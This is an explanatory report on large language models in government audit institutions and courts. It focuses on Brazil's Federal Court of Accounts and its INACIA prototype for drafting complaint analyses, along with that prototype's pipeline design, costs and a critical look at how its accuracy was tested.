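# Large language models in government audit institutions and courts: accuracy, human review and testing before live use

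## What do audit institutions and courts do, and where could a language model help?

Government audit institutions check how public bodies spend public money, and courts settle disputes under the law. In both, staff mostly work by reading files of complaints, contracts and replies, working out what happened, comparing it with the rules and writing a reasoned text. The writer or someone more senior then makes a decision based on that text. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also take in and produce text, and in the last few years audit institutions and courts have begun to use them in this work. The OECD's *Generative AI for anti-corruption and integrity in government* surveys early uses among audit institutions and anti-corruption agencies.

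### Audit offices, courts of accounts and ordinary courts

A supreme audit institution is a country's independent external auditor of public money. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) describes two main models. In the legislative model, the institution reports its audit findings to parliament, and a parliamentary committee takes them up with the government. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) follows this model. Its audit reports end in recommendations, and an agency that ignores one has to answer to Congress, not to GAO. Losing bidders for federal contracts can also bring a protest to GAO, and if the protest succeeds, GAO again makes a recommendation to the agency.

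In the jurisdictional model, the audit institution is a court of accounts. It can itself hold officials personally liable for irregularities or losses, whether its own auditors found them or a third party reported them. France's Cour des comptes, founded in the early nineteenth century, influenced many of the others. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's money, has no judicial powers despite its name. There is also a board model, which is close to the legislative model except that a group makes the decisions instead of a single head.

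Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), helps Congress oversee federal spending and rules on cases. Its nine judges are called ministers. Congress chooses six and the President three, and they sit all together or in two chambers of four. In its management report for 2025, TCU (2026) counts 5,560 new cases, R$10.41 billion (reais) in debts and fines, 168 people barred from appointed posts and 48 firms declared unfit.

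TCU can open a case on its own initiative, whereas an ordinary court waits for a party to bring a dispute and then rules on the parties' claims. People who complain to TCU are closer to informants than to claimants, and they must ask separately to become parties.

### One complaint, from filing to ruling

TCU's *TC 040.144/2023-2* (2024) concerns an online auction that the regional labour court of Minas Gerais held in October 2023 to hire security guards for its buildings. The court valued the contract at about R$25.9 million. One bidder, TBI Segurança, meant to offer R$22,705,000 but typed R$22,705. The government's procurement site warned the firm that the bid was below half the estimate, but the firm confirmed it and did not withdraw it within the fifteen seconds allowed. TBI blamed a fault in the site. The labour court was unsure whether this was true and cancelled the auction, and two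 rivals appealed against the cancellation. After the state data-processing company reported that the site had worked normally, the court revived the auction and disqualified TBI. Its official had failed to find TBI's replies to the two appeals, which were in a zipped folder on the site, so the court made this decision without reading them.

**Filing.** TBI sent TCU a complaint. Any person or company may file one in procurement cases, in any format. According to TCU's 2021 terms of reference for an AI drafting module, a complaint typically identifies the parties and the tender, describes the alleged irregularities, cites the rules and rulings that support the allegations, states the requests, and attaches the evidence as annexes.

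**Admissibility.** TCU's auditors, who are career staff and not judges, then ask five questions. Is this person entitled to complain? Is the text clear, and does it give the author's name and address? Is there some evidence of the irregularity? Is the matter within TCU's powers? Would a public interest be at stake if the allegations were true? TBI's complaint passed, but when TCU staff reviewed 115 complaints about urban infrastructure, they found 25 that the auditors had proposed not to admit. If a complaint is admissible, auditors also weigh its risk, the sum involved and its importance. In a case about the tourism agency Embratur, TCU (2026) calls this step the summary examination.

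**Request for an urgent measure.** TBI wanted the auction stopped at once. TCU grants such a request only if the legal claim is plausible, waiting carries a real danger, and the suspension would not itself do serious harm, for instance by interrupting an essential service. The auditors thought they had too little information on the last two conditions and proposed hearing from the labour court first. The rapporteur, the judge in charge of the case, disagreed and suspended the auction on 23 February 2024. He did so because the labour court was already checking the runner-up's offer and might soon finish, and because the existing contract for guards ran until October. The full court confirmed his order five days later.

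After the labour court replied, the auditors wrote their final instruction, which set out the facts, the legal analysis and a proposed decision. They agreed that the labour court had overlooked TBI's replies. But the labour court had later read them and had secured the best price on offer, so the auditors proposed to lift the suspension and only notify the labour court of its lapse.

On 15 May 2024 the TCU judges reached the opposite conclusion and ordered the labour court to annul the auction. The rapporteur accepted that the unread replies would probably have changed nothing, but he thought the labour court had still violated the firm's right to be heard. TBI had also sued in an ordinary federal court on the same grounds, and the federal judge had refused to halt the auction. TCU did not consider itself bound by that refusal because its jurisdiction is separate.

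In a single case, the rapporteur overruled the auditors twice, although both had read the file carefully. An instruction is advice, so a ruling that departs from it does not prove that the instruction was badly done. This matters when scoring a machine's draft by comparing it with what people decided.

*INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reviewing one case takes about 30 hours and costs $1,750 before it reaches the judges. With some 2,000 cases of this kind a year, that would be 60,000 hours annually. The size of this workload explains the interest in language models, although the figures are rough estimates by a team, including TCU staff, that was building a prototype to draft such instructions.

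### Language models, and how to score them

A large language model is a program that extends a text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adding one. Its developers first train it on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, sort complaints or draft a letter. Pereira and colleagues explain that this suited TCU because the court has too few past cases to train a specialised model in the usual way.

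That procedure does not guarantee that the output is true. *Hallucination* is the usual name for output that is fluent but false or unsupported, such as a citation to a ruling that does not exist. A reader cannot spot it from the wording, because a wrong ruling number looks like a right one.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* is the usual way to reduce hallucination. A search program finds passages in a collection of documents, such as a court's past rulings, and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can base its answer on them and a reader can check it against them. The answer can still be no better than the passages retrieved. TCU's *TC 011.708/2026-3* (2026), on a tender for road designs, shows how a passage can mislead. According to the headnote, the complaint failed and the court refused to suspend the tender, but in the operative part, many pages later, the court suspends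 it. The rapporteur had changed his position after hearing a colleague, and the headnote still matches his first vote. A system that retrieved the headnote and reported it accurately would give the opposite of the actual outcome.

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a model's output to choose its next step, such as running a search, opening a file, doing a calculation or drafting a paragraph, as well as to produce the final text. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process until the task is finished. In a pipeline, by contrast, the designers fix the order of the steps beforehand.

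Three scores recur in tests of these systems. Suppose a set of case files contains ten contract values, and a system returns eight values, of which six are right. *Precision* is the share of what it returned that is right, 6/8 or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of what it should have returned that it did return, 6/10 or 0.60. *F1* combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

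The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that returned a single value, and got it right, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. None of the three scores reflects how serious an error is. If a system read TBI's intended bid as R$22,705, that would count as one wrong value, the same as an error in the centavos.

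### From search to decision

The table lists the tasks in a case like TBI's in rough order of how much judgement they require, starting with the least.

| Task | In a complaint about a tender | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find earlier rulings on the same clause | The rulings found; the missed ones stay out of sight |
| Transcription | Turn a scanned contract into text | The scanned page |
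| Extraction | Pull out names, dates, values and allegations | The passage in the file |
| Summary | Condense a long complaint into a few paragraphs | The whole complaint, and a view of what matters in it |
| Classification | Assign each allegation to a type of irregularity | A list of types, with doubtful cases |
| Legal assessment | Judge whether a claim is plausible | Statutes, past rulings and argument |
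| Recommendation | Propose to suspend, to ask for documents or to close the case | The assessment, and the likely consequences |
| Decision | Rule | Nothing outside the judges' own authority, short of a challenge |

Even extracting facts from documents is harder than it looks. According to TCU's terms of reference, nearly all complaints and replies in its archive arrived on paper, and the scans are full of misread characters and broken tables. Clean text can also contradict itself. In the road-design case, the auditors' instruction has the public bidding session on 23 February 2026 in one paragraph and on 25 February in another, and it has two different numbers for the same annex. An extraction program could return either version and still match the text.

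Even summarizing a complaint requires legal judgment. TBI's main grievance was the allegedly faulty website, but that argument failed with both the auditors and the judges. TBI won on the unread replies, which were third on its list. If a summary had kept only the main grievance, the judges would not have seen the winning argument and TBI would have lost.

Competent people can disagree about the right answer in a legal assessment. The road-design tender deducted 10 to 20 points from the technical score of firms with past penalties. The auditors considered the matter settled by two earlier rulings against the same kind of clause by the same agency. The rapporteur, Benjamin Zymler, had not sat in the chamber that gave those rulings, and he first voted to dismiss the complaint. He reasoned that the procurement statute orders agencies to consider past performance and that they need not wait for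 detailed regulations. Augusto Nardes, who had written one of the earlier rulings, held that the statute makes the regulations a condition. Zymler then agreed to suspend the tender while keeping his view of the law open. The court suspended it unanimously in July 2026 but had not yet settled the underlying question. A model that found both earlier rulings and applied them correctly would have reached the same conclusion as the auditors, but with no certainty about what the court would finally hold.

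Making a recommendation also involves choosing a remedy. In TBI's case, the auditors and the rapporteur agreed that the labour court had failed to read the replies in time, but disagreed on whether that called for a notice or an annulment. A decision depends on who has the authority to make it, as well as on who would make it well.

The tasks also build on one another. TCU's planners warned in 2021 that an error at one stage carries into the next and compounds the errors made there. If a system is right nine times in ten at each of four steps, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about two times in three.

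### Why a mistake costs more here

A bad summary could have more serious consequences at TCU than in most offices, where an apology is enough to correct it. The labour court made a clerical mistake when an official did not find two documents in a folder. The official's superiors corrected it within weeks and the rapporteur doubted that it had affected the result, but the labour court still lost the whole auction. Procedural rights protect the chance to be heard, whether or not the hearing would have changed anything. If a model's summary left out a party's defence and no one at TCU checked the original, TCU would be open to the same objection that it upheld against the labour court.

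Under the Brazilian constitution, a TCU decision that imposes a debt or a fine is itself an enforceable title (TCU, *Cobrança Executiva*, 2026). The state can begin collection without first suing to establish that the money is due. A wrong name or a misplaced digit in the file can therefore lead to a demand on someone's property.

Judges also have to give reasons, and the auditors' instruction matters here even though it is only advisory. In both cases above, the rapporteur copied the instruction word for word into the published ruling as its report section. Any errors in that text, whether a person or a language model drafted it, would appear under the court's name, even when the judges reject the auditors' proposal. Others then rely on the ruling. Nardes pointed out that the court's answer on past penalties would affect future federal, state and municipal tenders.

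An audit office such as GAO, which cannot compel anyone, depends even more on being believed. OECD/IDI treat reputation as a safeguard of independence because trust makes it politically riskier to interfere with an audit institution, and attempts to weaken one often start with attempts to discredit it. They cite a 2023 survey of 166 institutions that found independence declining worldwide for the third consecutive round. If an audit report contained an invented citation, a minister could use it to dismiss the rest of the report.

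## How does a pipeline turn a complaint into a draft recommendation?

INACIA, the prototype that TCU commissioned to draft instructions, took in the documents of a complaint and produced a proposed recommendation. Pereira and colleagues, a team that included researchers at the University of Campinas, two start-ups and TCU staff, describe its steps in enough detail to trace how it handled a complaint. The design dates from the period of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and parts of it make sense only given the limits of models at that time.

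The winning bid for the work, NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria's *Proposta de Pesquisa e Desenvolvimento Tecnológico* (2022), dates from six months before the release of ChatGPT. Models then accepted between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens at a time (a token is roughly a word), too few for many case files. The two start-ups therefore planned to cut each document into short passages, ask the model the same question about every passage, combine the answers, and use the result to build the next question. They expected to need hundreds of such small tasks. By the time they built the prototype, GPT-4 could take 32,000 tokens, enough to fit many complaints in full, but they kept the idea of chaining small tasks.

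### Turning files into text

A complaint reaches TCU as a main document plus attachments such as contracts, invoices, photographs or company papers. INACIA first converted all of this to plain text. Apache Tika, a free program, extracted text from files that already contained it, such as PDFs exported from a word processor. If Tika found no characters, INACIA sent the file to Microsoft's Form Recognizer, which turns page images into text and records where the tables are. To choose both tools, the team compared their output by eye with that of rival products, on a sample of at least five documents a year from 2019 to 2022.

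The weak point is the condition for switching from one tool to the other. TCU's terms of reference show that the older scans had already been through character recognition, so these files may already contain text with errors. Tika would return that text, and the better tool would never run. The team measured the share of invalid characters in each file, but that measure would miss a 5 misread as a 6, because both are valid characters.

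### The form and the list of allegations

INACIA then filled in a form with 23 fields for basic facts about the case, including the complainant's name and identity number, the agency, the contract's value, the tender's stage and the law that applies to it. The model received the form, an explanation of each field and the first two pages of the complaint, which usually contain most of these facts.

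For any fields still empty, INACIA searched the rest of the file with queries the developers had written in advance. It used BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for passage length. It matches words rather than meanings, so a query for "estimated value" can miss a contract that uses the term "reference price". The model then read the retrieved passages and completed the form.

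INACIA's form can be complete and still contain the wrong value. It has one field for the value and another for whether that value is an estimate. The file in TBI's case contained three amounts: the labour court's estimate, the bid that the firm meant to enter and the bid that it typed. Only one of these belongs in the value field.

In the next step, GPT-4 listed what the complainant alleged and what they wanted TCU to do, this time reading the entire main document. The prompt, which Pereira and colleagues print, has four parts: an instruction to extract the allegations and requests, a sample list to imitate, two rules, and the text of the complaint. One rule explains that an allegation may concern a breach of a law, a regulation or a contract, among other things. The other requires the list to follow the order of the complaint. Neither requires a page number or a quotation, so a reviewer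 who doubts an item has to search the complaint for it.

This list matters more than its length suggests. INACIA used it to judge admissibility, to assess the claim's chances and to write the draft.

### Admissibility

INACIA worked through TCU's five admissibility questions one at a time, including whether the complainant was entitled to file and whether the complaint involved the public interest. For each question, an agent wrote search queries and ran them over four collections: TCU's past rulings, federal statutes, TCU's internal rules and the documents of the case. To check whether the complainant was entitled to file, for instance, it might search for who has standing to file a complaint with TCU and then look up the complainant in the case documents.

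The search engine, NeuralSearchX, used BM25 to gather documents that shared words with the query, then ranked them by relevance with a neural network tuned for Brazilian Portuguese. The language model used the top-ranked documents to write a paragraph explaining how they supported an answer, followed by the answer, yes or no.

The answer was yes if the agent found confirmation that the complaint met a criterion, and no otherwise. A failed search therefore produced the same result as a complaint that was really defective. TCU's terms of reference, however, call for a degree of confidence with each verdict on admissibility, and for a warning when missing information prevents a proposal on an urgent measure.

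Pereira and colleagues reproduce one of INACIA's explanations, for a complaint about a 2021 auction by IBAMA, Brazil's environmental agency. The complainant alleged, among other things, that IBAMA had accepted a firm that lacked a required bankruptcy certificate. INACIA found a public interest, citing a possible loss to the treasury, restricted competition, a risk of poor performance, fraud, and a risk to the effectiveness of public policy. TCU's own template for this paragraph separates such harms with "OR", and the auditor picks what fits. INACIA listed all five together without linking them to specific allegations, so the explanation tells an auditor little about why it found a public interest, though the finding may well be right.

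### Danger in delay

Of the three conditions that TCU sets for suspending a tender, INACIA handled danger in delay and plausibility in quite different ways.

For danger in delay (*periculum in mora*), the program first set aside documents that contained the exact phrase "minuta de contrato", or draft contract, because a draft can look like the real thing. If the file held fewer than five documents, it kept them all. It then established two facts. Has anyone signed a contract, or is one in force? Has anything delayed, cancelled or suspended the contracting? A keyword search and the model both looked for the contract, while the model alone looked for delays. Fixed code then applied this rule:

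danger in delay = no contract signed or in force, and no delay, cancellation or suspension

The reasoning is that TCU can no longer stop a signed contract and need not hurry to stop a tender that has already stalled. The code returned "accepted" or "rejected" with the identifiers of the documents the searches had found. The model wrote the paragraph for the instruction only after that, so its wording could not change the verdict.

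TBI's case shows how each half of the rule can produce a wrong verdict even when the model's statement about the file is true and the code runs as its developers intended. If the model reported the labour court's existing contract for guards as a contract in force, the code would find no danger, although the rapporteur counted that contract as a reason to suspend the auction. If the model reported that the auction had been cancelled but missed that it was later revived, the code would also reach the wrong verdict.

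Auditors check several things that INACIA's two rules do not cover. Under TCU's terms of reference, they check whether an appeal is still pending at the agency, whether the goods or services are essential, and whether an existing contract could cover the gap. Some tenders only fix a price at which agencies may buy later. For these, auditors also check how much of the agreed quantity remains, because agencies can still buy after the agreement is signed.

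INACIA's filter for drafts could wrongly remove other documents. For example, it would drop a notice suspending a tender if the notice mentioned the draft contract. Signatures are also hard to detect from text, because a signature on a scan is part of an image. NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria had planned a separate image-recognition network to detect them, but in the published description this step uses only text.

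### Likelihood of success

The other test, *fumus boni iuris* (literally "smoke of good law"), is whether the claim looks well founded. INACIA relied on the model alone for every step of this test.

An agent took the allegations from the earlier list, planned what information it needed, and searched the case documents, the statutes and TCU's past rulings. It followed a pattern called ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches. The agent then labelled each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded or inconclusive. In a further prompt, the model received all the labelled allegations, wrote a paragraph of reasons and assigned one of the same three labels to the whole case.

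The pipeline must then combine three labels into one. TBI's main grievance failed and the third on its list won the case, so one sound allegation can be enough. A majority vote among the labels would have gone against TBI. Pereira and colleagues describe no fixed rule for combining labels, and they concede that the system had little knowledge of what takes precedence: statute or case law, newer or older legislation, "one claim or all claims". The gap lies partly in the law, since the judges in the road-design case disagreed about how a statute and earlier rulings fitted together. But an auditor who settles such a question has to argue for the answer, whereas INACIA's model could produce one without anyone having chosen a principle.

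### Assembling the recommendation

In the last step, the model received the earlier results (the verdict on admissibility, the two tests for an urgent measure and the analysis of the claims), along with guidelines and sample recommendations by experienced auditors. It then wrote the instruction one section at a time.

Pereira and colleagues point out that much of the recommendation recombines existing material. TCU's terms of reference list the usual proposals, which are to refuse the complaint; to admit it and find it justified, partly justified or unjustified; to grant or deny the urgent measure, or hear the agency first; to request documents; to join the file to another case; and to close it. Some of these follow almost mechanically from earlier answers. For example, if there is no danger in delay, TCU has no ground to suspend the tender without a hearing. The model still wrote this part,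 and the published account mentions no check that the final text agreed with the verdict the code had reached.

The recommendation also depended on what the earlier steps had looked for. In one example from Pereira and colleagues, the auditor's recommendations included possibly attaching the file to a related case, but none of the steps they describe searched for related cases.

INACIA produced one finished draft, whereas TCU had originally planned to have the auditor choose from lists. Under TCU's terms of reference, the software would rank ready-made passages of analysis for each alleged irregularity. After the auditor chose from these, the software would list proposals that fit the choice, leaving out any that were impossible at that stage of the case, such as refusing a complaint that TCU had already admitted. The auditor would still decide between a proposal and its opposite.

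### Where code decides and where the model decides

| Step | Who or what sets the searches | What produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Developers, in advance | The model, from the passages it receives |
| Allegations and requests | No search; the model reads the complaint | The model |
| Admissibility | The model | The model, yes or no for each criterion |
| Danger in delay | Developers, with some documents going straight to the model | Code, from two reported facts |
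| Likelihood of success | The model | The model, for each allegation and then for the case |
| Recommendation | No search | The model, from the earlier results |

Fixed code suits an institution that must treat like cases alike, because the same facts always give the same verdict. A lawyer can also read the rule and object to it, and a correction applies to every later case. Fixed code works where the institution can state the rule beforehand and a few facts settle the matter. Legal plausibility is too varied for that, so INACIA's designers had the model assess it.

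Still, INACIA's division of work between code and the model did not always suit the legal questions. In procurement cases any person or company may complain to TCU, so a single line of code could have settled whether the complainant was entitled to do so. INACIA instead used an agent to search for the answer, and the agent could get it wrong. Auditors assess danger in delay by weighing several circumstances against each other, but INACIA applied two rigid rules, and the code still depended on the model to report the facts correctly.

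### How an early error travels

Because errors compound from one step to the next, TCU's planners decided to buy the whole chain under one contract and not in separate lots. A fifth step makes the earlier invented example, in which each step is right nine times in ten and the failures are independent, noticeably worse. Of 1,000 complaints, 900 get through the first step correctly, then 810, 729, 656 and finally about 590:

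0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

For the whole chain to be right in 90% of cases, each step would have to be right in about 98%.

Failures are rarely independent. A bad scan can spoil both the form and the list of allegations in the same case, and when failures overlap like this, more cases get through every step without an error. The share would range from 50%, if no two steps ever failed on the same complaint, to 90%, if all five failed on exactly the same ones. Pereira and colleagues scored only INACIA's final recommendations, so where it fell in this range is unknown. The start-ups' bid had included a separate test set for each small task, followed by a test of the complete chain.

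Cutting documents into passages, as the bid proposed, adds another kind of error. In one of the bid's worked examples, the program answers yes if the model says yes to any passage. Suppose a file has 50 irrelevant passages and the model wrongly says yes to 2% of such passages. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A model that reads the whole document at once avoids this problem.

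The effect of an error depends on the step where it occurs. A wrong answer on danger in delay affects one section of the draft and the proposal that rests on it. A missing allegation does more damage. If the list had left out TBI's complaint about the unread replies, the agent assessing the claim's chances would have had no reason to search for rulings on the right to be heard, and the draft would have discussed only the other grievances. Its sections would still agree with one another because they all rest on the same list.

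Pereira and colleagues present the modular design as a protection because a reviewer can correct one section and keep the rest. That works for a wrong date, but if the list of allegations is missing one, every step that uses the list has to run again. They also note that an institution could add manual checks between the steps. The list of allegations would be a good place for one because it is short and used three times. TCU had planned an earlier check, in which complainants would upload the complaint, see the form the software had filled in, and correct it before filing.

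TCU, though, required the prototype to run without human intervention, to find out what the technology could handle. Mitchell, Leite and colleagues report in *ASSERTIA* that TCU later replaced INACIA with AssertIA, in which an auditor works with several agents at each step. Newer models can read much longer files at once, process page images directly and plan more of their own searches, so a system built today could merge several of INACIA's steps, but an auditor would then have fewer intermediate results to inspect.

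### What a draft costs

Pereira and colleagues report that INACIA processed a case in under 20 minutes at an initial cost of $10. They estimate that processing a case by hand takes about 30 hours and costs $1,750. For 2,000 cases a year, that is $20,000 with INACIA and $3.5 million by hand. They add that the system would pay for itself if it cut the auditors' time by 1%, which is consistent with their figures because 1% of $1,750 is $17.50, more than the $10 initial cost.

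But nobody has checked the $10 draft, while the $1,750 pays for one that an auditor is prepared to sign, so the saving depends on how long the checking takes. If an auditor needed 10 hours (an invented figure) to verify and correct a draft, the case would cost about $593 and TCU would save two thirds. If the auditor had to reread the whole file and spent 29 hours, the case would cost about $1,702 and TCU would save almost nothing. INACIA's recommendations reached an average F1 of only 0.43 against those of the auditors, so a quick check would not have been enough. The $10 also leaves out development, for which the two start-ups had asked R$6.2 million to cover the whole project, not just the prototype.

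The figure of 2,000 cases may also include complaints that aren't about procurement. TCU's terms of reference put complaints of every kind at about 2,000 a year, of which 20%, or some 400, concern procurement. INACIA's rules on danger in delay are written for cases with a tender and a contract. Complaints about other uses of federal money would probably need different rules, which TCU staff would first have to write down.

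## How accurate was the Brazilian prototype, and how sound was the test?

On average, about 59% of the points in INACIA's draft recommendations also appeared in the text by the auditor who had handled the same case, and about 40% of the auditor's points appeared in the draft. Pereira and colleagues got these figures by running the prototype on closed cases and having GPT-4, a model that INACIA itself used, compare the two texts. The figures roughly measure how much INACIA and the auditors agreed, but they don't measure how often INACIA was right.

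### The cases and the answer key

The team started with more than 1,000 closed files, kept procurement cases from 2019 to 2022, favoured those with a simpler analysis, and drew a random sample of 122 from those that remained. The scores therefore reflect performance on the easier part of TCU's procurement work. A complaint like TBI's, with several grievances and a further round of evidence, might not have passed the filter.

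Each case came with a finished instruction by a TCU auditor, which served as the answer key. GPT-4 extracted 33 variables per case from it as reference answers, and one researcher checked 30 cases by hand. According to the paper's first version, the main facts were correct in all 30. With a sample of that size, the true share of cases with such errors could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

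GPT-4 achieved this perfect result in the check by extracting facts from the auditor's instruction, a clean digital document with standard headings. INACIA had to find the same facts in the complaint and its attachments, some of which were poor scans. Pereira and colleagues published no score for INACIA's own extraction.

The key has 26 basic variables in the first version of the paper and 23 in the appendix of the later one. According to the first version, simple text-matching rules, not GPT-4, copied the recommendations out of the instructions. If the team kept to that method, the reference text for the recommendations was the auditor's own wording, not a model's paraphrase.

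The team scored only the recommendations, which it considered the last and most important step. But the answer key also held the auditors' verdicts on each admissibility question and on the conditions for an urgent measure. The team could have counted how often INACIA's "accepted" or "rejected" on danger in delay matched the auditor's verdict, without using a model to grade the answers. Some disagreement was inevitable, because an auditor could call a criterion partly met or the danger inconclusive, and INACIA was not designed to give those answers. Still, the counts would have shown which steps were weak. The bid by NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria had gone further and suggested comparing how long filing and analysis took before and after TCU adopted the system, for instance with A/B tests, which assign cases at random to the old or the new procedure.

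The test used closed cases, and INACIA searched a collection of TCU's past rulings that may have included the rulings in those same cases. The first version of the paper does not describe removing these rulings from the collection. If INACIA found any of them, its scores are higher than they would be on new complaints.

### How the checklist method works

The usual automatic scores for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that two texts share. They suit this task badly because two auditors can word the same proposal differently, and because "grant the request" and "deny the request" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word. The team instead used checklists, a method that three of its members, Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024), describe separately in *Check-Eval*.

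GPT-4 reads the auditor's recommendations and lists the elements that a matching text should contain. It then marks each element as present or absent in INACIA's recommendations. Finally, it does the reverse, listing the elements in INACIA's text and checking the auditor's text for them.

The paper on INACIA prints one list that GPT-4 drew from an auditor's text. It has five elements:

1. check whether the complaint meets the admissibility requirements, under three sets of provisions
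2. assess whether to attach the file to a related case
3. decide on denying the urgent measure
4. tell the complainant what TCU decides
5. consider closing the file

Suppose that INACIA's draft for this case admitted the complaint, denied the urgent measure and notified the complainant, but left out the related case and the closing of the file. It would contain three of the auditor's five elements, a recall of 0.60. Suppose also that GPT-4 found eight elements in the draft and that the auditor's text contained only three of them. Precision would be 3/8, or 0.375, and:

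F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 0.60 / (0.375 + 0.60) ≈ 0.46

The result depends on how finely GPT-4 divides a text. The first element on the printed list cites a statute, TCU's internal rules and a TCU resolution. If GPT-4 had listed these separately and the draft cited all three, the draft would contain five of seven elements, and its recall would rise from 0.60 to 0.71 with no change to either text. Pereira and colleagues note that the number of elements varies from case to case. The lowest recall they report is 0.059, which is what finding one element out of 17 would give, so some lists were probably much longer than the printed one.

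### The scores

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.429 |
| Standard deviation | 0.212 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Lowest case | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| Highest case | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |

The mean F1 averages the scores of the individual cases, which is why it is lower than the 0.48 one gets by combining the mean precision and the mean recall. With 122 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the mean F1 is:

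0.429 ± 1.96 × 0.225 / √122 ≈ 0.39 to 0.47

Based on the interval, a different random sample of similar cases would probably have produced much the same average. But the interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for mistakes by GPT-4 as the marker or the difference between these simpler cases and TCU's full workload.

The scores of individual drafts varied widely around the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the drafts had an F1 below 0.20 or above 0.65. At least one draft had nothing in common with the auditor's text by the precision measure, and another matched it almost completely.

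Pereira and colleagues call this a moderate level of accuracy with room for improvement, which is fair. Both versions of the paper report the same scores, but they describe the system differently. The introduction to the first version says that INACIA "analyzes and issues decisions" and mentions "autonomous decision-making". In the later version, the researchers add a section on limitations, where they acknowledge that free-form recommendations are hard to compare with the auditors' work. They conclude that INACIA could support auditors with greater speed and security, but the test did not measure its effect on speed or security.

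### Which score is which?

The paper on INACIA defines precision as how consistent the machine's text is with the auditor's, and recall as how consistent the auditor's text is with the machine's. These definitions are nearly the same. The discussion of the results does not clarify the difference, because it explains both numbers as the share of elements found in INACIA's recommendations, which is recall.

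In *Check-Eval*, Pereira and colleagues state that the list drawn from the reference text measures recall and the list drawn from the text under test measures precision. If the team used the same convention in both papers, INACIA left out about 60% of what the auditors proposed, and about 40% of what it did propose was not in their text, so its main fault was omission.

If the labels for precision and recall were reversed, the mean F1 would still be 0.429, because swapping them doesn't affect the formula. The practical lesson would change, though, because an auditor can delete an unnecessary proposal after reading the draft but may have to go back to the file to find a missing one.

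### A wrong outcome can score as well as a missing formality

Every element on a checklist has the same weight, although the proposals in TCU's terms of reference range from granting an urgent measure to sending someone a copy of the instruction. On the printed list, a draft that differed from the auditor's only on the urgent measure would contain four of the five elements, for a recall of 0.80. A draft that only left out notifying the complainant would have the same recall. The first error could stop a tender that should go ahead, while an auditor could fix the second by adding one sentence.

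GPT-4's wording is also a problem, because several elements on the printed list name a question to settle without giving the auditor's answer. In the English translation, the third element is to "decide whether to reject" the urgent measure, so a lenient marker could count a draft that proposed granting the measure as a match. The Portuguese original points more clearly towards denial, but the element on admissibility is just as open in both languages, and a draft that refused the complaint could satisfy it. Some of the overlap may therefore come from drafts that covered the same topics as the auditor but reached the opposite conclusion.

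The scores also lack a simple baseline, such as a fixed template that admits every complaint, denies the urgent measure, notifies the complainant and closes the file. Without using any information from the case, this template would contain four of the five elements on the printed list, a recall twice INACIA's average. It would do worse in cases that called for a suspension or a request for documents. Running it on all 122 cases would have shown how much of INACIA's score came from analysing the complaint and how much from the standard phrases of a TCU instruction.

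### Can GPT-4 mark the drafts?

GPT-4 wrote the checklists and decided which elements were present, so a misreading at either stage would directly affect the score. The paper on INACIA reports only a small human check. The team showed an auditor five examples with a score below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the auditor agreed that the low-scoring drafts were inconsistent with the reference text and the high-scoring ones consistent.

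Five agreements out of five are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 55%. The examples were also easy to judge, because they were very good or very bad matches, which are the simplest to tell apart. The average draft scored 0.429, which is in the range the auditor never saw. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 60% of the drafts would fall in that range.

The team's other evidence comes from SummEval, a public collection of machine-written summaries of news articles that people have rated for four qualities. Pereira and colleagues compared the checklist method with two earlier ways of using a language model to grade text. GPTScore rates a text by the probability a model assigns to it, and G-Eval has GPT-4 work through evaluation steps before grading. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings. A value of 1 means the method and the people ranked the summaries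 in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column is recalculated from the four scores in each row.

| Method | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency | Published average | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.605 | 0.503 | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| G-Eval | 0.507 | 0.547 | 0.582 | 0.455 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| GPTScore | 0.449 | 0.381 | 0.434 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

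The published average for the checklist method, 0.623, is higher than all four of the numbers beside it, so it cannot be their mean. *Check-Eval* explains that the team averaged the human ratings over the four qualities and then calculated one correlation. This is legitimate, but it tends to give a higher figure because averaging cancels out some of the noise in the ratings. GPTScore's published average is exactly the mean of its row, which suggests that the table compares numbers calculated in different ways. With plain means throughout, the checklist method's lead over G-Eval, which does better on relevance and coherence, shrinks from 0.109 to 0.017.

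The SummEval test also used a different variant of the method. GPT-4 wrote its checklist for the news summaries from a definition of the quality being assessed, such as consistency, but for INACIA it drew the checklist from an auditor's text. Good results on SummEval are therefore weak evidence that the INACIA variant works, also because a news summary is so different from a proposal to suspend a tender.

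A smaller experiment in *Check-Eval* comes closer to TCU's task. It used 32 pairs of Portuguese legal texts that legal experts had rated for similarity, and drew checklists from both texts in each pair, as the team did for INACIA. The combined F1 had an average correlation of 0.58 with the experts' ratings. With only 32 pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.29 to 0.77, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model may introduce bias or errors when writing or applying a checklist.

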